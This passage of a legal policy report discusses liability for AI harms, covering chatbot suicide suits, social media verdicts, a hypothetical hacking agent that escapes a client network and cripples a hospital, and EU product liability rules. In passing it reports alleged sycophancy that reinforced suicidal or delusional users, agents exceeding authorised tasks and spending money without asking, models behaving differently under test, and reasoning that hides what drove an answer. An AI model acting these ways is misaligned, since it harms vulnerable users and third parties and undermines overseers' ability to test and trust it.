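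An invented example shows when this incentive matters. A developer thinks there is a 20% chance that its model has a flaw that would cause $100 million of harm. A free test would reveal the flaw, and fixing it would cost $30 million. If the developer doesn't test, it has a 10% chance of having to pay for any harm, so its expected loss is 20% × 10% × $100 million, or $2 million. If it tests and finds the flaw, its records would almost guarantee that it lost in court if it left the flaw in place, so it would have to fix the model. The expected cost of testing is therefore 20% × $30 million, or $6 million.

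The company will therefore skip the test, even though testing would prevent $20 million of expected harm. But if an untested model had a 40% chance of leading to a successful suit, skipping the test would cost the company an expected $8 million, so it would run the test. Companies have the strongest incentive not to test when victims seldom sue or seldom win, which is also when lawsuits deter least.

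Insurance might not help. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025), who works for a company that insures AI, favors a carefully designed insurance requirement for AI developers. But he acknowledges that critics have found insurers encouraging clients to avoid liability by hiding information.

Courts do try to punish deliberate ignorance. In *Borel*, the Fifth Circuit held that a manufacturer must test its products and is held to "the knowledge and skill of an expert," so the asbestos companies could not escape liability by saying they had never checked. But Borel's lawyers could prove what the companies should have known because doctors had been publishing on asbestos for decades. Few outsiders can study an unreleased AI model, so a plaintiff would struggle to show what a missing test would have found.

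The strongest argument against Ramakrishnan is that lawsuits also force companies to disclose information they would otherwise keep secret, and the best example is tobacco. Minnesota's separate settlement in 1998 required the companies to open their internal files to the public, and the national settlement included similar terms. According to *Open Doorway to Truth* (2009), these terms led to the release of about 70 million pages. By 2021 the archive had grown to more than 92 million pages, and Glantz (2021), in *Tobacco documents*, counted 1,033 research papers, news stories, reports and books based on it. The files suggested that the companies knew their "light" cigarettes were no safer than ordinary ones.

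This was only partly due to lawsuits. In 1994 someone leaked papers from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco. *The move to open* describes how his university fought in court to keep the papers public and how they later helped the states' lawyers. The archive also has gaps. *Tobacco industry issues management organizations* refers to the companies' history of destroying documents, and *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence the Food and Drug Administration-Commissioned Institute of Medicine Report* notes that the companies have withheld some important papers as confidential.

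Ramakrishnan agrees that lawsuits can bring out evidence. He notes that the family of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after using ChatGPT, has already alleged that OpenAI rushed a model to market over the objections of its safety researchers. He adds that plaintiffs have more reason to look for such facts under negligence than under strict liability, because negligence requires them to prove carelessness.

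But discovery can only produce records that exist, and the tobacco industry's history also supports Ramakrishnan's concern. In the early 1980s Victor DeNoble, a scientist at Philip Morris, found signs that nicotine was addictive in rats. The company stopped him from publishing and closed his laboratory in 1984. He told Congress ten years later that executives had worried about lawsuits. The documents he had already written could eventually come out, but there were no results to disclose from the experiments he never got to run.

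Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could make developers pay extra damages if they failed to investigate a danger that later hurt someone, or failed to hire independent evaluators. In the example above, the company would risk higher damages by not testing, which could be enough to make it test. He doubts that such penalties would be enough for the most dangerous models, because a victim must still win a lawsuit and the developer must be able to pay. The public also needs the results of those tests before the model hurts anyone.

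## What have courts done in AI cases so far?

A developer's incentive to test its models depends on how likely it thinks a court is to make it pay damages, and it has few rulings to judge by. Most decisions in AI injury cases up to December 2026 concern whether a suit can go ahead, and much of what the public knows about these cases comes from plaintiffs' unproven allegations. The most informative jury verdicts come from social media cases.

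### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to invented characters on the chatbot app Character.AI. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google, which had recently hired the founders and licensed the company's technology. She alleged that the app's design made children emotionally dependent on it.

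The defendants replied that the chatbot was a service and that the First Amendment protected its output as speech, according to *In early ruling, federal judge defines Character.AI chatbot as product, not speech*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of Garcia's claims go ahead. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its failure to check users' ages, but not for claims about ideas expressed in a conversation. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the output was speech. The article's title goes further than she did, because she left the company free to raise the argument again.

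Conway also kept Google in the case, ruling that Garcia had sufficiently alleged that Google gave Character.AI significant help and knew of the harms. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy group whose lawyers represented Garcia, emphasizes this ruling. If other judges agree, people harmed by a small developer that cannot pay may be able to collect from a larger company that backed it.

Conway ruled only on a motion to dismiss, so she did not decide whether the app had harmed Setzer. No jury will either, because Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle this case and several similar ones on undisclosed terms. Garcia's suit ended less than two years after her son's death, much sooner than the Toyota or Tesla cases. But no appeals court reviewed Conway's ruling, and other judges don't have to follow it.

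### The suits against OpenAI

The law firm Tyson & Mendes' *Raine v. OpenAI* reports that Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024. He killed himself in April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and strict product liability, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged his suicidal thoughts and discouraged him from telling them. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports their allegation that OpenAI already had technology to block requests for copyrighted material but chose not to use it for conversations about self-harm. Proving this would help them show that a safer design was practical.

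By early 2026, plaintiffs had filed a dozen such suits around California. Judge Stephen Murphy coordinated twelve of them, including *Raine*, in the San Francisco Superior Court's order of February 3, 2026, so that one judge could manage them together. OpenAI supported coordination, while Adam's father opposed it. Murphy also paused further challenges to the complaints until a new judge took over. According to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), the group had grown to 33 cases by December, under Judge Ethan Schulman.

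Most of the plaintiffs in the first group were suing over harm to adults. *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, a post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, lists five deaths among the eight cases in the original request for coordination, and three of those who died were adults. The other three plaintiffs survived but say that ChatGPT damaged their mental health. In four of the cases, the families also allege that OpenAI broke a California criminal law against deliberately encouraging suicide, but this will be hard to prove because the words came from a model.

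All eight plaintiffs blame similar design features. In their request, their lawyers listed ChatGPT's memory for personal details, its humanlike manner, its ways of prolonging conversations, and its sycophancy, or tendency to agree with and flatter users. The same documents and experts will therefore matter in every case, but each family will still have to show how those features affected a particular person.

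In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Connecticut, after ChatGPT had apparently agreed with his delusion that she was spying on him. A bank representing her estate sued in California state court, in one of the twelve coordinated cases, and Soelberg's estate sued in federal court. OpenAI asked Judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the federal suit under the *Colorado River* doctrine, which allows a federal court to step aside when a state case should resolve the same dispute.

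Seeborg refused to halt the federal suit on April 13, 2026. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* reports that he doubted the state cases would resolve everything, because a company may know that its product could lead users to harm themselves without knowing that it could lead them to harm others. The distinction is sensible, since a warning about one danger does not cover the other. He did not decide whether OpenAI was at fault. Because of his ruling, two courts may judge much of the same evidence and could disagree, as the Florida and Delaware judges did over Zantac.

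### Shootings, medicine and legal advice

People are now suing over the kind of misuse described at the start of this report. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University, and one victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped him plan the attack. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, OpenAI asked a federal court in Florida in September 2026 to dismiss a suit over the shooting. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to give a warning that might have prevented the attack.

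Months before a shooter killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026, OpenAI banned the shooter's account but did not tell the police. Seven victims' families sued OpenAI in California in April, as Field (2026) reports in *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT Role In Canada School Shooting*. In later suits, plaintiffs alleged that public relations officials had overruled a recommendation by OpenAI's safety team to alert the authorities, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). OpenAI disputes this account. Discovery could settle the question, because such a discussion would probably have left messages.

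Other plaintiffs are suing over medical or legal advice from ChatGPT. The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that kept her alive, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*. A Florida pastor says bad advice led him to put off treatment until he had a massive blood clot in his lungs, as Law360 reports in *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*. The insurer Nippon Life alleges that ChatGPT practiced law without a license by helping a woman pursue litigation without a lawyer.

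In May 2025 a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI in an earlier case about false information. Mark Walters, a radio host, had sued over an answer from ChatGPT that falsely described him as an embezzler. The journalist who received the answer soon realized it was untrue. The judge held that a reasonable reader would not have taken it as fact, partly because OpenAI warned users about mistakes. She also rejected the argument that OpenAI was negligent simply for releasing a chatbot it knew could be wrong. If other courts apply this reasoning to physical injuries, plaintiffs will have to identify a specific precaution that the developer should have taken.

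### The Raine case so far

*Raine* concerns GPT-4o, which was ChatGPT's main model when Adam used it.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | OpenAI releases GPT-4o |
| September 2024 | Adam Raine starts using ChatGPT |
| April 2025 | He dies |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 replaces GPT-4o as the default, though paying users soon regain access; his parents sue |
| November 2025 | OpenAI files its answer, blaming misuse |
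| February 2026 | The court coordinates the twelve cases; ten days later, OpenAI retires GPT-4o from ChatGPT |
| December 2026 | The coordinated cases continue before Judge Schulman |

Twenty months after Adam's death, the families are still "learning whether the law can hold the frontier AI developer responsible," in the words of KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. GPT-4o has been gone from ChatGPT for about ten months, so a verdict would come too late to make it safer.

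OpenAI and Character.AI both changed their products before any verdict. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI published a post about safeguards it hoped to improve, and a month later it introduced parental controls. Character.AI stopped minors from having open-ended conversations in November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. The lawsuits probably contributed to these decisions, though legislators, regulators and journalists were also pressing both companies. This is some evidence that a lawsuit can influence a company well before it reaches a jury, at least when the victims are children and the case gets heavy news coverage.

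### The verdicts against Meta and YouTube

In March 2026, two juries reached verdicts on the design of social media. The California case was the first of three test trials chosen from the claims of about 1,600 plaintiffs. K.G.M., the 20-year-old plaintiff, said she had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine, and blamed features such as endless scrolling for her addiction and mental health problems. Snap and TikTok settled with her before the trial.

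In Los Angeles Superior Court's *Defendants' Demurrer to Master Complaint and Three Short Form Complaints* (2023), Judge Carolyn Kuhl had rejected the plaintiffs' strict product liability claims, which would have required the jury to decide whether Instagram was a defective product, but let them sue for negligence. The jury therefore had to decide whether the companies had been careless in designing and running their platforms, whether they had failed to warn users, and whether this was a substantial factor in K.G.M.'s injuries. A substantial factor does not have to be the only or main cause.

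The plaintiff's lawyers called experts on addiction and used internal documents to show what the companies knew. Meta blamed her troubled home life and pointed out that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause. Nobody could show how she would have fared without Instagram. Most studies of teenagers find only a weak average link between social media use and poor mental health, so a court that strictly required proof that social media use doubled the risk of illness might well have stopped the case before trial. The verdict is better evidence that the companies were careless than that they caused her illness.

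On March 25 the jury found both companies negligent and awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages. That is a trivial sum for Meta or Google, but if all 1,600 plaintiffs won as much, the total would be $9.6 billion.

A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million for breaking the state's consumer protection law. The jury found that Meta had misled consumers about safety and endangered children, according to Stanford Law School's *Architectural Negligence*. Jurors saw evidence from the state attorney general's investigation and internal warnings that the company had disregarded. The state's task was much easier than K.G.M.'s because it did not have to prove that Instagram or Facebook had made any particular child ill. Meta said it would appeal the New Mexico verdict, and Google said it would appeal the California one.

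Lawyers suing AI companies welcomed the California verdict at once. Tech Justice Law's *The Jury Has Spoken* connects it to the suits over GPT-4o and argues that both social media and AI companies should answer for the foreseeable results of their design choices. Stanford Law School's article explains that the Meta cases survived early challenges because the plaintiffs complained about design rather than about what users posted, and that discovery then gave them the documents that persuaded the juries.

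The article goes too far in calling the legal setup of the Meta cases and *Nippon Life* identical. An insurer that wants to recover its legal costs is in a very different position from a child who became ill. A plaintiff can criticize endless scrolling without mentioning any post, but a chatbot harms people mainly through its words. A judge could see sycophancy as a design flaw or as a way of expressing opinions. But chat records show exactly what the model wrote before someone died, so plaintiffs may have better evidence against a chatbot than K.G.M. had against Instagram.

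### States and campaign groups join in

State governments have also moved from suing social media companies to suing chatbot developers. On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of eight states sued OpenAI in separate state courts, as Florida had done in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, and that many of the allegations resemble those the states had recently settled with Meta. The states also accuse OpenAI of collecting children's data without proper consent.

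These states, like those that sued the tobacco companies, can afford a long case, and they can seek penalties for misleading the public without having to trace every injury to ChatGPT. But a law against deception works best when the company has made promises. A developer that said little about safety would be harder to sue under such a law, even if its model were more dangerous.

The states' complaints also cover rogue agents and cite OpenAI's disclosures about the attack on Hugging Face. Iowa has a separate claim over how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. These claims put something close to the escape case before a court, even though Hugging Face has not sued.

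In November four advocacy groups went further and asked a California court to halt development by five leading AI companies, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). They allege in Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) that AI agents infiltrated an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police, among other incidents. Few of these incidents would be worth an ordinary damages claim, which helps explain why the groups are asking for an injunction instead.

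### How the defenses have fared

OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a "software based service" rather than a product, according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). If courts agree, plaintiffs cannot rely on strict product liability. Judge Conway rejected a similar argument for claims about Character.AI's design, but Judge Kuhl accepted one for social media. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes a wider split over whether platforms are products. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article from the University of Minnesota's law school, expresses doubt that strict product liability applies to language models at all.

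The product-or-service dispute probably matters less than the attention it gets suggests. K.G.M. won on negligence after losing her product liability claims, and the OpenAI plaintiffs are suing for negligence too. Calling ChatGPT a service may also create another problem for OpenAI. Epstein Becker Green's *Built to Blame* explains that Nippon Life treats the company as a provider of professional services, which would have to meet a profession's standards.

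Free speech could be a stronger defense because it might also defeat a negligence claim. It failed at the first stage in *Garcia*, but only provisionally. OpenAI has raised it in the Florida State University litigation, where the widow replied that the First Amendment does not shield the company's conduct, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

A newer case shows how difficult it could be to separate design from ideas. Charbel Habib alleges that ChatGPT drew his 15-year-old son, Mathias, into dark philosophical conversations that led to the boy's suicide in April 2026. A claim about those ideas alone would fall outside the part of *Garcia* that treated the app as a product. But Habib also alleges that ChatGPT kept talking after Mathias asked whether he should kill himself. This claim concerns a missing safeguard, and a court could uphold it without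 imposing liability for discussing philosophy.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects websites from liability for what other people post. Technology companies usually raise it early to try to end a case before discovery. Meta made a similar argument in both of its cases, but the courts let the design and consumer protection claims proceed. The defense should be even weaker for chatbots, because they write their own answers. Character.AI did not rely on it when it tried to get Garcia's suit dismissed, though OpenAI listed it among its defenses in *Raine*. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Gorsuch suggested that the law would not protect text that AI generates, but his remark does not bind any court.

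When a user attacks someone, developers can argue that they had no duty to control third parties, since the law does not usually require people to stop a stranger's crime. One exception dates from 1976, when the California Supreme Court held that a psychotherapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable steps to protect that person. ChatGPT is not a therapist, and because it has over a billion users, a general duty to report every worrying conversation could swamp the police with false alarms. That argument is much less convincing once a company's own staff have singled out an account as dangerous, as the Tumbler Ridge families allege. Courts can also require measures short of a police report. In April 2026, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker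 to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*.

In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI argued that Adam had misused ChatGPT by breaking its rules, which barred minors from using the service without a parent's consent. It also said that ChatGPT had urged him more than 100 times to seek help. These facts could reduce OpenAI's share of the blame, but they are unlikely to defeat the whole claim if the misuse was foreseeable. The jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* held Tesla partly responsible even though the driver had plainly ignored his duty to watch the road. OpenAI knew that teenagers used ChatGPT, and a distressed 16-year-old is less able than an adult driver to protect himself by following the rules.

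## Could a victim prove that an advanced AI system was at fault?

No family suing over a chatbot has yet had to prove its case at trial. When one does, the chat records will at least show what the model wrote and which company ran it. The evidence would be much more scattered if several companies had built an agent that did damage on someone else's computers.

Suppose a developer sells access to a model. A software company retrains the model on examples of computer break-ins, connects it to hacking tools and sells the result as an agent that finds security flaws. A security firm runs the agent to test a client's network. The agent leaves that network, breaks into a hospital's network and disables the laboratory computers. A patient with a blood infection gets the right antibiotic seven hours late and dies. Her daughter sues all three companies for negligence in an American court.

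| What the daughter has to show | Best evidence | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Which agent broke in | Network records, matched with the agent's log | Hospital and security firm |
| Which model the agent used | Records of requests to the model | Software company and developer |
| The break-in caused the death | Medical chart and laboratory records | Hospital |
| Each company was careless | Safety tests, contracts and internal messages | Each company |
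| Proper care would have prevented the break-in | Repeat runs with the missing safeguard added | Nobody, until an expert does them |

The daughter can probably get her mother's chart without suing anyone. She needs discovery to get most of the other evidence. She also needs the hospital to cooperate, but it may be wary because the companies will blame its poor security.

### Tracing the break-in to a model

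The hospital's network records should show the time of each command and the internet address it came from. That address may lead to a server the security firm rented. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, the company's engineers published a technical timeline of the intrusion, which Ramakrishnan cites. But Hugging Face employs many AI specialists, and OpenAI disclosed that its own models were responsible. A hospital might have neither the specialists nor such a disclosure.

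The next piece of evidence is the agent's log, which records its instructions, plans, tool use and results. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026) argues that courts should treat this log as the main evidence and use it to find the point where the agent departed from its authorized task. In one of Yao's examples, a man asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship. The log would show when the agent went from arranging meetings to spending money, and whether it asked him first. In the hospital case, the log would show whether the security firm had told the agent to stay inside the client's network.

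This is a sound approach if the log is complete. But the security firm keeps the log and has an obvious interest in what it contains. The log can be checked against the developer's records of requests to its model, but the daughter's lawyers would have to act fast because OpenAI has normally deleted such records after 30 days. If the software company had downloaded an openly released model and run it on its own servers, the developer would have no records.

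A log is also better evidence of what an agent did than of why it did it. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a jury could easily mistake this for a reliable account of why the model acted. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers put hints into test questions. When the company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint to reach its answer, it mentioned the hint in its written reasoning only 25% of the time.

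### Would more care have saved the patient?

The daughter has to prove two links, one of which is medical. In 2020 a ransomware attack on a hospital in Düsseldorf forced an ambulance to take a woman to another city, and she died. German prosecutors investigated the hackers for negligent homicide but concluded that she would probably have died anyway. The evidence was stronger after a 2024 attack on a company that ran blood tests for London hospitals. One hospital trust found that a long wait for a test result had contributed to a patient's death.

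The plaintiff must also show that the carelessness caused the break-in, since the agent might have done the same even with every reasonable precaution. Ramakrishnan reports Weil's argument that this requirement will defeat many plaintiffs. If a developer skipped a safety test, for example, the plaintiff has to show that the test would have revealed the problem and that the developer would then have fixed the model or held it back.

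Suppose there is a 70% chance that proper care would have prevented the break-in and a 70% chance that the patient would have lived if the break-in hadn't happened. If the two are independent, the chance that proper care would have saved her is only 49%. Jurors usually decide each question separately, so the daughter could still win, but she has little margin for weak evidence on either question.

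Repeat runs could help the victim a great deal. An expert can put an agent back in the same situation as often as the budget allows, which isn't possible with a patient who has taken a drug. Suppose the expert builds a copy of the client's network and runs two versions of the agent 1,000 times each, with the security firm's instructions. The developer's original model leaves the network 10 times, and the retrained model leaves it 120 times. The relative risk is 12, so the formula from the drug cases gives a probability of 11/12, or about 92%, that the retraining was responsible. The expert could then add a missing safeguard and see how much less often the agent leaves.

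This requires the exact version of the model, the same tools and settings, and a convincing copy of the network. The companies may have replaced all of these by the trial. A judge could order them to preserve the model and let a neutral expert run the tests under a confidentiality order.

Rare failures also make fault harder to prove, because testing can miss them. If a developer shows that its agent never left the network in 1,000 runs, the true escape rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, customers who ran the agent a million times a year would see about 3,000 escapes.

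The agent may also behave differently in a replay than it did in real use. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues warn that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous abilities could go undetected before release. An expert's replay would have the same problem, so a break-in during the replay is stronger evidence than the lack of one.

Interpretability research, which tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal calculations, cannot yet settle such a dispute. Yao calls it an open research problem that cannot serve as legal proof. In 2025, Anthropic researchers who traced the internal steps behind a model's answers said their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. A plaintiff would need an explanation of the specific response that caused the harm, and the method may not provide one.

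The opacity of AI need not stop a victim from proving that a company was careless. Some legal scholars think it will overwhelm negligence law, but Ramakrishnan replies that judges decide cases about human error without understanding the brain. They look at how a company trained its staff, what it knew and how often accidents happened, and they can do the same for a company that releases a model. Opacity still makes causation harder to prove, though running the model repeatedly can largely substitute for explaining its inner workings.

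Courts have also lowered the standard of proof for causation when a defendant's own carelessness made proof difficult. Ramakrishnan cites *Haft v. Lone Palm Hotel* (1970), in which a father and son drowned in a motel pool that had no lifeguard. Because nobody saw what happened, the California Supreme Court required the motel to prove that the lack of a lifeguard had not caused the deaths. A company that deployed an AI agent without keeping a log would be in much the same position. However, judges do this only in some cases, and the plaintiff generally has to show clear carelessness first.

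### What should each company have done?

No court has decided what tests a careful developer would run on a model that can hack. The daughter could start with the companies' promises. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which describe how they plan to manage the risks of more capable models. If the developer ignored its own framework, a jury would probably treat that as good evidence that it was careless.

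Safety evaluations can help either side. In its answer to the Raines' suit, OpenAI said that GPT-4o had passed thorough testing, including tests related to users' mental health. In the hospital case, the developer might show that its model had stayed within its assigned network in every test. The daughter's expert could reply that the whole industry knew models can behave differently when tested, so a careful company would also have monitored the agent in use. If the model had failed a test, that would hurt the developer's defense far more than this argument would.

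Each company can also blame someone else. The developer will say that the retraining removed its safeguards. The software company will say that its customer gave the agent an open internet connection. The security firm will say that it trusted a tool it bought from experts. According to Yao, California's AB 316 bars companies from defending themselves simply by saying that an AI system acted autonomously. But the law does not settle each company's share of the fault. It would help to ask, as the National Academies guide for judges suggests, whether people used the model for the purpose it was designed for. If the developer had sold a general assistant and banned its use for hacking, the software company would look much more at fault.

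The division of fault matters most when a defendant cannot pay. Suppose the jury awards the daughter $10 million and assigns 60% of the fault to the security firm, 30% to the software company and 10% to the developer. If the first two are bankrupt, she collects $1 million in a state where each defendant pays only its share. The developer owes her all $10 million in a state that lets her recover the whole sum from any defendant.

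National borders make this harder. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, imagines a company in Southeast Asia that builds a medical chatbot on an openly released American model. If the chatbot gives harmful advice, a local court can deal with the company that deployed it, but the American developer's responsibility is unsettled.

### When a criminal runs the agent

If a criminal gang bought the agent and used it to attack the hospital, the developer would argue that the gang's crime, rather than its own carelessness, caused the death. Two older cases cited by Ramakrishnan suggest how courts might respond. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the maker of the fertilizer in the bomb. But in a suit over the 2001 anthrax letters, the Florida Supreme Court held that a laboratory handling anthrax has a duty to guard against its theft and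 criminal use.

A model with strong hacking abilities falls between fertilizer and anthrax. Like fertilizer, it has many legitimate uses, but its makers know much more about its dangers than a fertilizer company knows about any particular buyer. In April 2026, Anthropic delayed the public release of a model because of what it could do in a cyberattack. A rival that released a similar model without safeguards could hardly argue that an attack on a hospital was unforeseeable.

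It would be harder to prove that the model made any difference. If the gang could have used five other equally capable models, the developer will argue that the attack would have happened anyway. An expert could test this by giving one group the model and another group only the tools already available, then comparing how many people in each succeed. But as more companies release models with the same abilities, the measured difference will shrink. Courts have not decided whether a careless developer can escape liability by pointing to its equally careless competitors.

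### Finding someone to testify

Nearly every step so far depends on an expert, and Ramakrishnan explains why plaintiffs may struggle to find one. Most people who understand the leading models work for the companies that make them. Many independent testers used to work for those companies, and he thinks it reasonable to assume that many still own shares in them. For example, several staff at METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, came from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Such groups also need developers' permission to study unreleased models, and they could lose that access if they testified against a developer. Academics are more independent, but their field also relies heavily on the companies.

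The shortage of experts is probably less severe for simple questions. Many computer security experts could trace the break-in to the security firm's server, but far fewer could say what a careful developer would have done before releasing the model. The daughter needs that testimony for her claim against the richest defendant.

### A rule for obvious malfunctions

Ramakrishnan proposes bringing the malfunction doctrine from product liability into negligence law, which already has a similar rule called *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself." In the classic English case, a barrel of flour fell from a warehouse window and hit a man, who recovered damages without showing what the workers had done wrong.

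Ramakrishnan proposes that courts treat some AI behavior the same way. If a model does something that would be a serious crime or an intentional tort if a person did it, or that plainly violates people's expectations of safety, the plaintiff could take her case to a jury without further proof of carelessness. The jury could still find for the developer. In a stronger version, the developer would lose unless it proved it had been careful. Breaking into a hospital is a crime, so the daughter could rely on either version.

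His rule would make the lack of experts less damaging and raise the value of a settlement. She would still have to prove which model was involved and that the break-in killed her mother. The rule also works less well with three defendants, since an agent's bad behavior does not show which of them was careless.

A more basic objection is that a malfunction may be weak evidence of carelessness. Suppose careful developers make 90% of the agents in use, and a careless developer's agent is five times as likely as a careful developer's to break into a stranger's network. Careless developers would then account for only 36% of break-ins. If their agents were 20 times as likely to break in, the share would rise to 69%. Nobody knows the real ratio. Ramakrishnan's view that releasing a dangerous model can itself be careless answers part of this objection.

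Under the rule, negligence law could also lose one of its advantages over strict liability, the incentive it gives plaintiffs to uncover facts. Ramakrishnan thinks plaintiffs will keep investigating because evidence of bad conduct can bring punitive damages. He also doubts that it is fair to make an injured person pay for an investigation that mainly benefits the public.

The weaker version of his rule is worth adopting now, because it only gives the jury a chance to decide and the developer has the records it needs to defend itself. The stronger version makes the most sense against a company that failed to keep usable logs, because using it that way would give every company a reason to keep them.

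### Strict liability, or treating the agent as an employee

Strict liability would help the daughter more, because she would not have to show that a particular safeguard would have stopped the agent. That supports Weil's preference for strict liability in a case like hers, where the missing safeguard is hard to evaluate.

But the worry about discouraging useful releases applies to this agent too. It can help a hundred hospitals repair their networks, but a strictly liable developer would pay for the one attack and get no credit for the attacks the agent prevented. Limiting strict liability to abnormally dangerous abilities would not resolve this, because a model that can attack a power grid on its own might qualify, but one that finds flaws in complicated code is harder to classify. Ramakrishnan also predicts that when causation is uncertain, judges will quietly consider how careless the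 developer was, whatever the official rule is.

Vicarious liability makes employers answer for their employees' wrongs. If courts extended it to AI agents, it would cover the purely financial harm that negligence law often leaves out. But employers are normally not liable when an employee is acting on business of his own. If an agent used to buy party supplies defrauds a stranger in an unrelated conversation, the company running it could escape liability, even though this is the kind of behavior people fear from agents. The daughter's case is stronger because the agent's job was to break into networks, and it merely attacked the wrong one.

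Vicarious liability fits the developer badly. Once the software company has bought and changed the model, it is hard to say the agent works for the developer. Liability also depends on whether the agent behaved badly, when it would be more useful to ask whether the company did. In one of Ramakrishnan's examples, a user shows signs of being suicidal to one chatbot and a week later asks another, from the same company, about tall buildings nearby. The second chatbot had no information about the first conversation, so it did nothing careless, but the company could have connected the two.

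### The European Union's answer

European law will soon give someone like the daughter several of these advantages. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, treats software, including AI systems and programs people use over the internet, as a product. A company that sells a defective product has to pay for death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data, even if it was careful. The directive does not cover free, open-source software that its makers supply outside commercial activity.

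The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. The original text gave December 9, but the EU has since corrected the date, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Older products stay under the previous rules, which matters less for AI than for cars because companies replace AI models so often.

The claimant still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, as Mondaq's *Defective by Design* explains. But once she presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose the evidence it holds. The order must be proportionate, and trade secrets receive some protection. This is a major change in much of Europe, though American plaintiffs already have broader disclosure rights.

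Besides the presumptions of defect for withheld evidence and obvious malfunctions, the directive requires a court to presume a defect if the product did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm the claimant suffered. The court must presume causation if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes. The rule that could matter most for AI applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult even after disclosure. The claimant then need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely, and the court must presume them. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

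In the hospital case, the agent's break-in looks like an obvious malfunction, so the software company would have to prove that its product was not defective. The daughter could also sue the developer if the model was a defective component. Each would then be liable for the full amount. If the software company had instead substantially changed a finished product outside the original maker's control, the directive would treat it as a manufacturer too.

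The directive has gaps. The hospital cannot use it to recover the cost of repairing its computers, because it excludes property used only for professional purposes. A company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time. AI developers will try this defense when a model behaves in a way nobody expected. A victim's best reply is that the industry already knows its agents sometimes go beyond their assigned tasks, even if it can't predict which one will do it next.

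Member states had to write these rules into national law by December 9, 2026, and many were slow. The first adopted its law around the start of the year, according to CMS's *Transposition Time Updates*. By June, about a third had published draft laws, according to Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* (2026) finds that the drafts differ on disclosure, compensation for emotional harm and the defense for undiscoverable defects. Claimants may therefore try to sue in the country whose rules favor them most. If a state misses the deadline, its residents generally cannot enforce the directive directly against a private company. Within the United Kingdom, only Northern Ireland has to adopt the rules.

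The security firm that ran the agent is largely outside the directive because it used the product rather than making or selling it. In 2022, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have helped here by covering claims based on carelessness, including those against users of AI systems. It would also have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's carelessness had caused what the AI did.

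In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee an agreement on it. Technology companies had argued that the new product rules made the proposal unnecessary, and the Commission was trying to reduce the regulatory burden on business. Axel Voss, the member of the European Parliament in charge of the proposal, called the withdrawal a strategic mistake. The hospital case supports his view, since the daughter would have to prove the security firm's carelessness under ordinary national law, with whatever access to the firm's logs that law allows.

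## Do regulators judge technical risks better?

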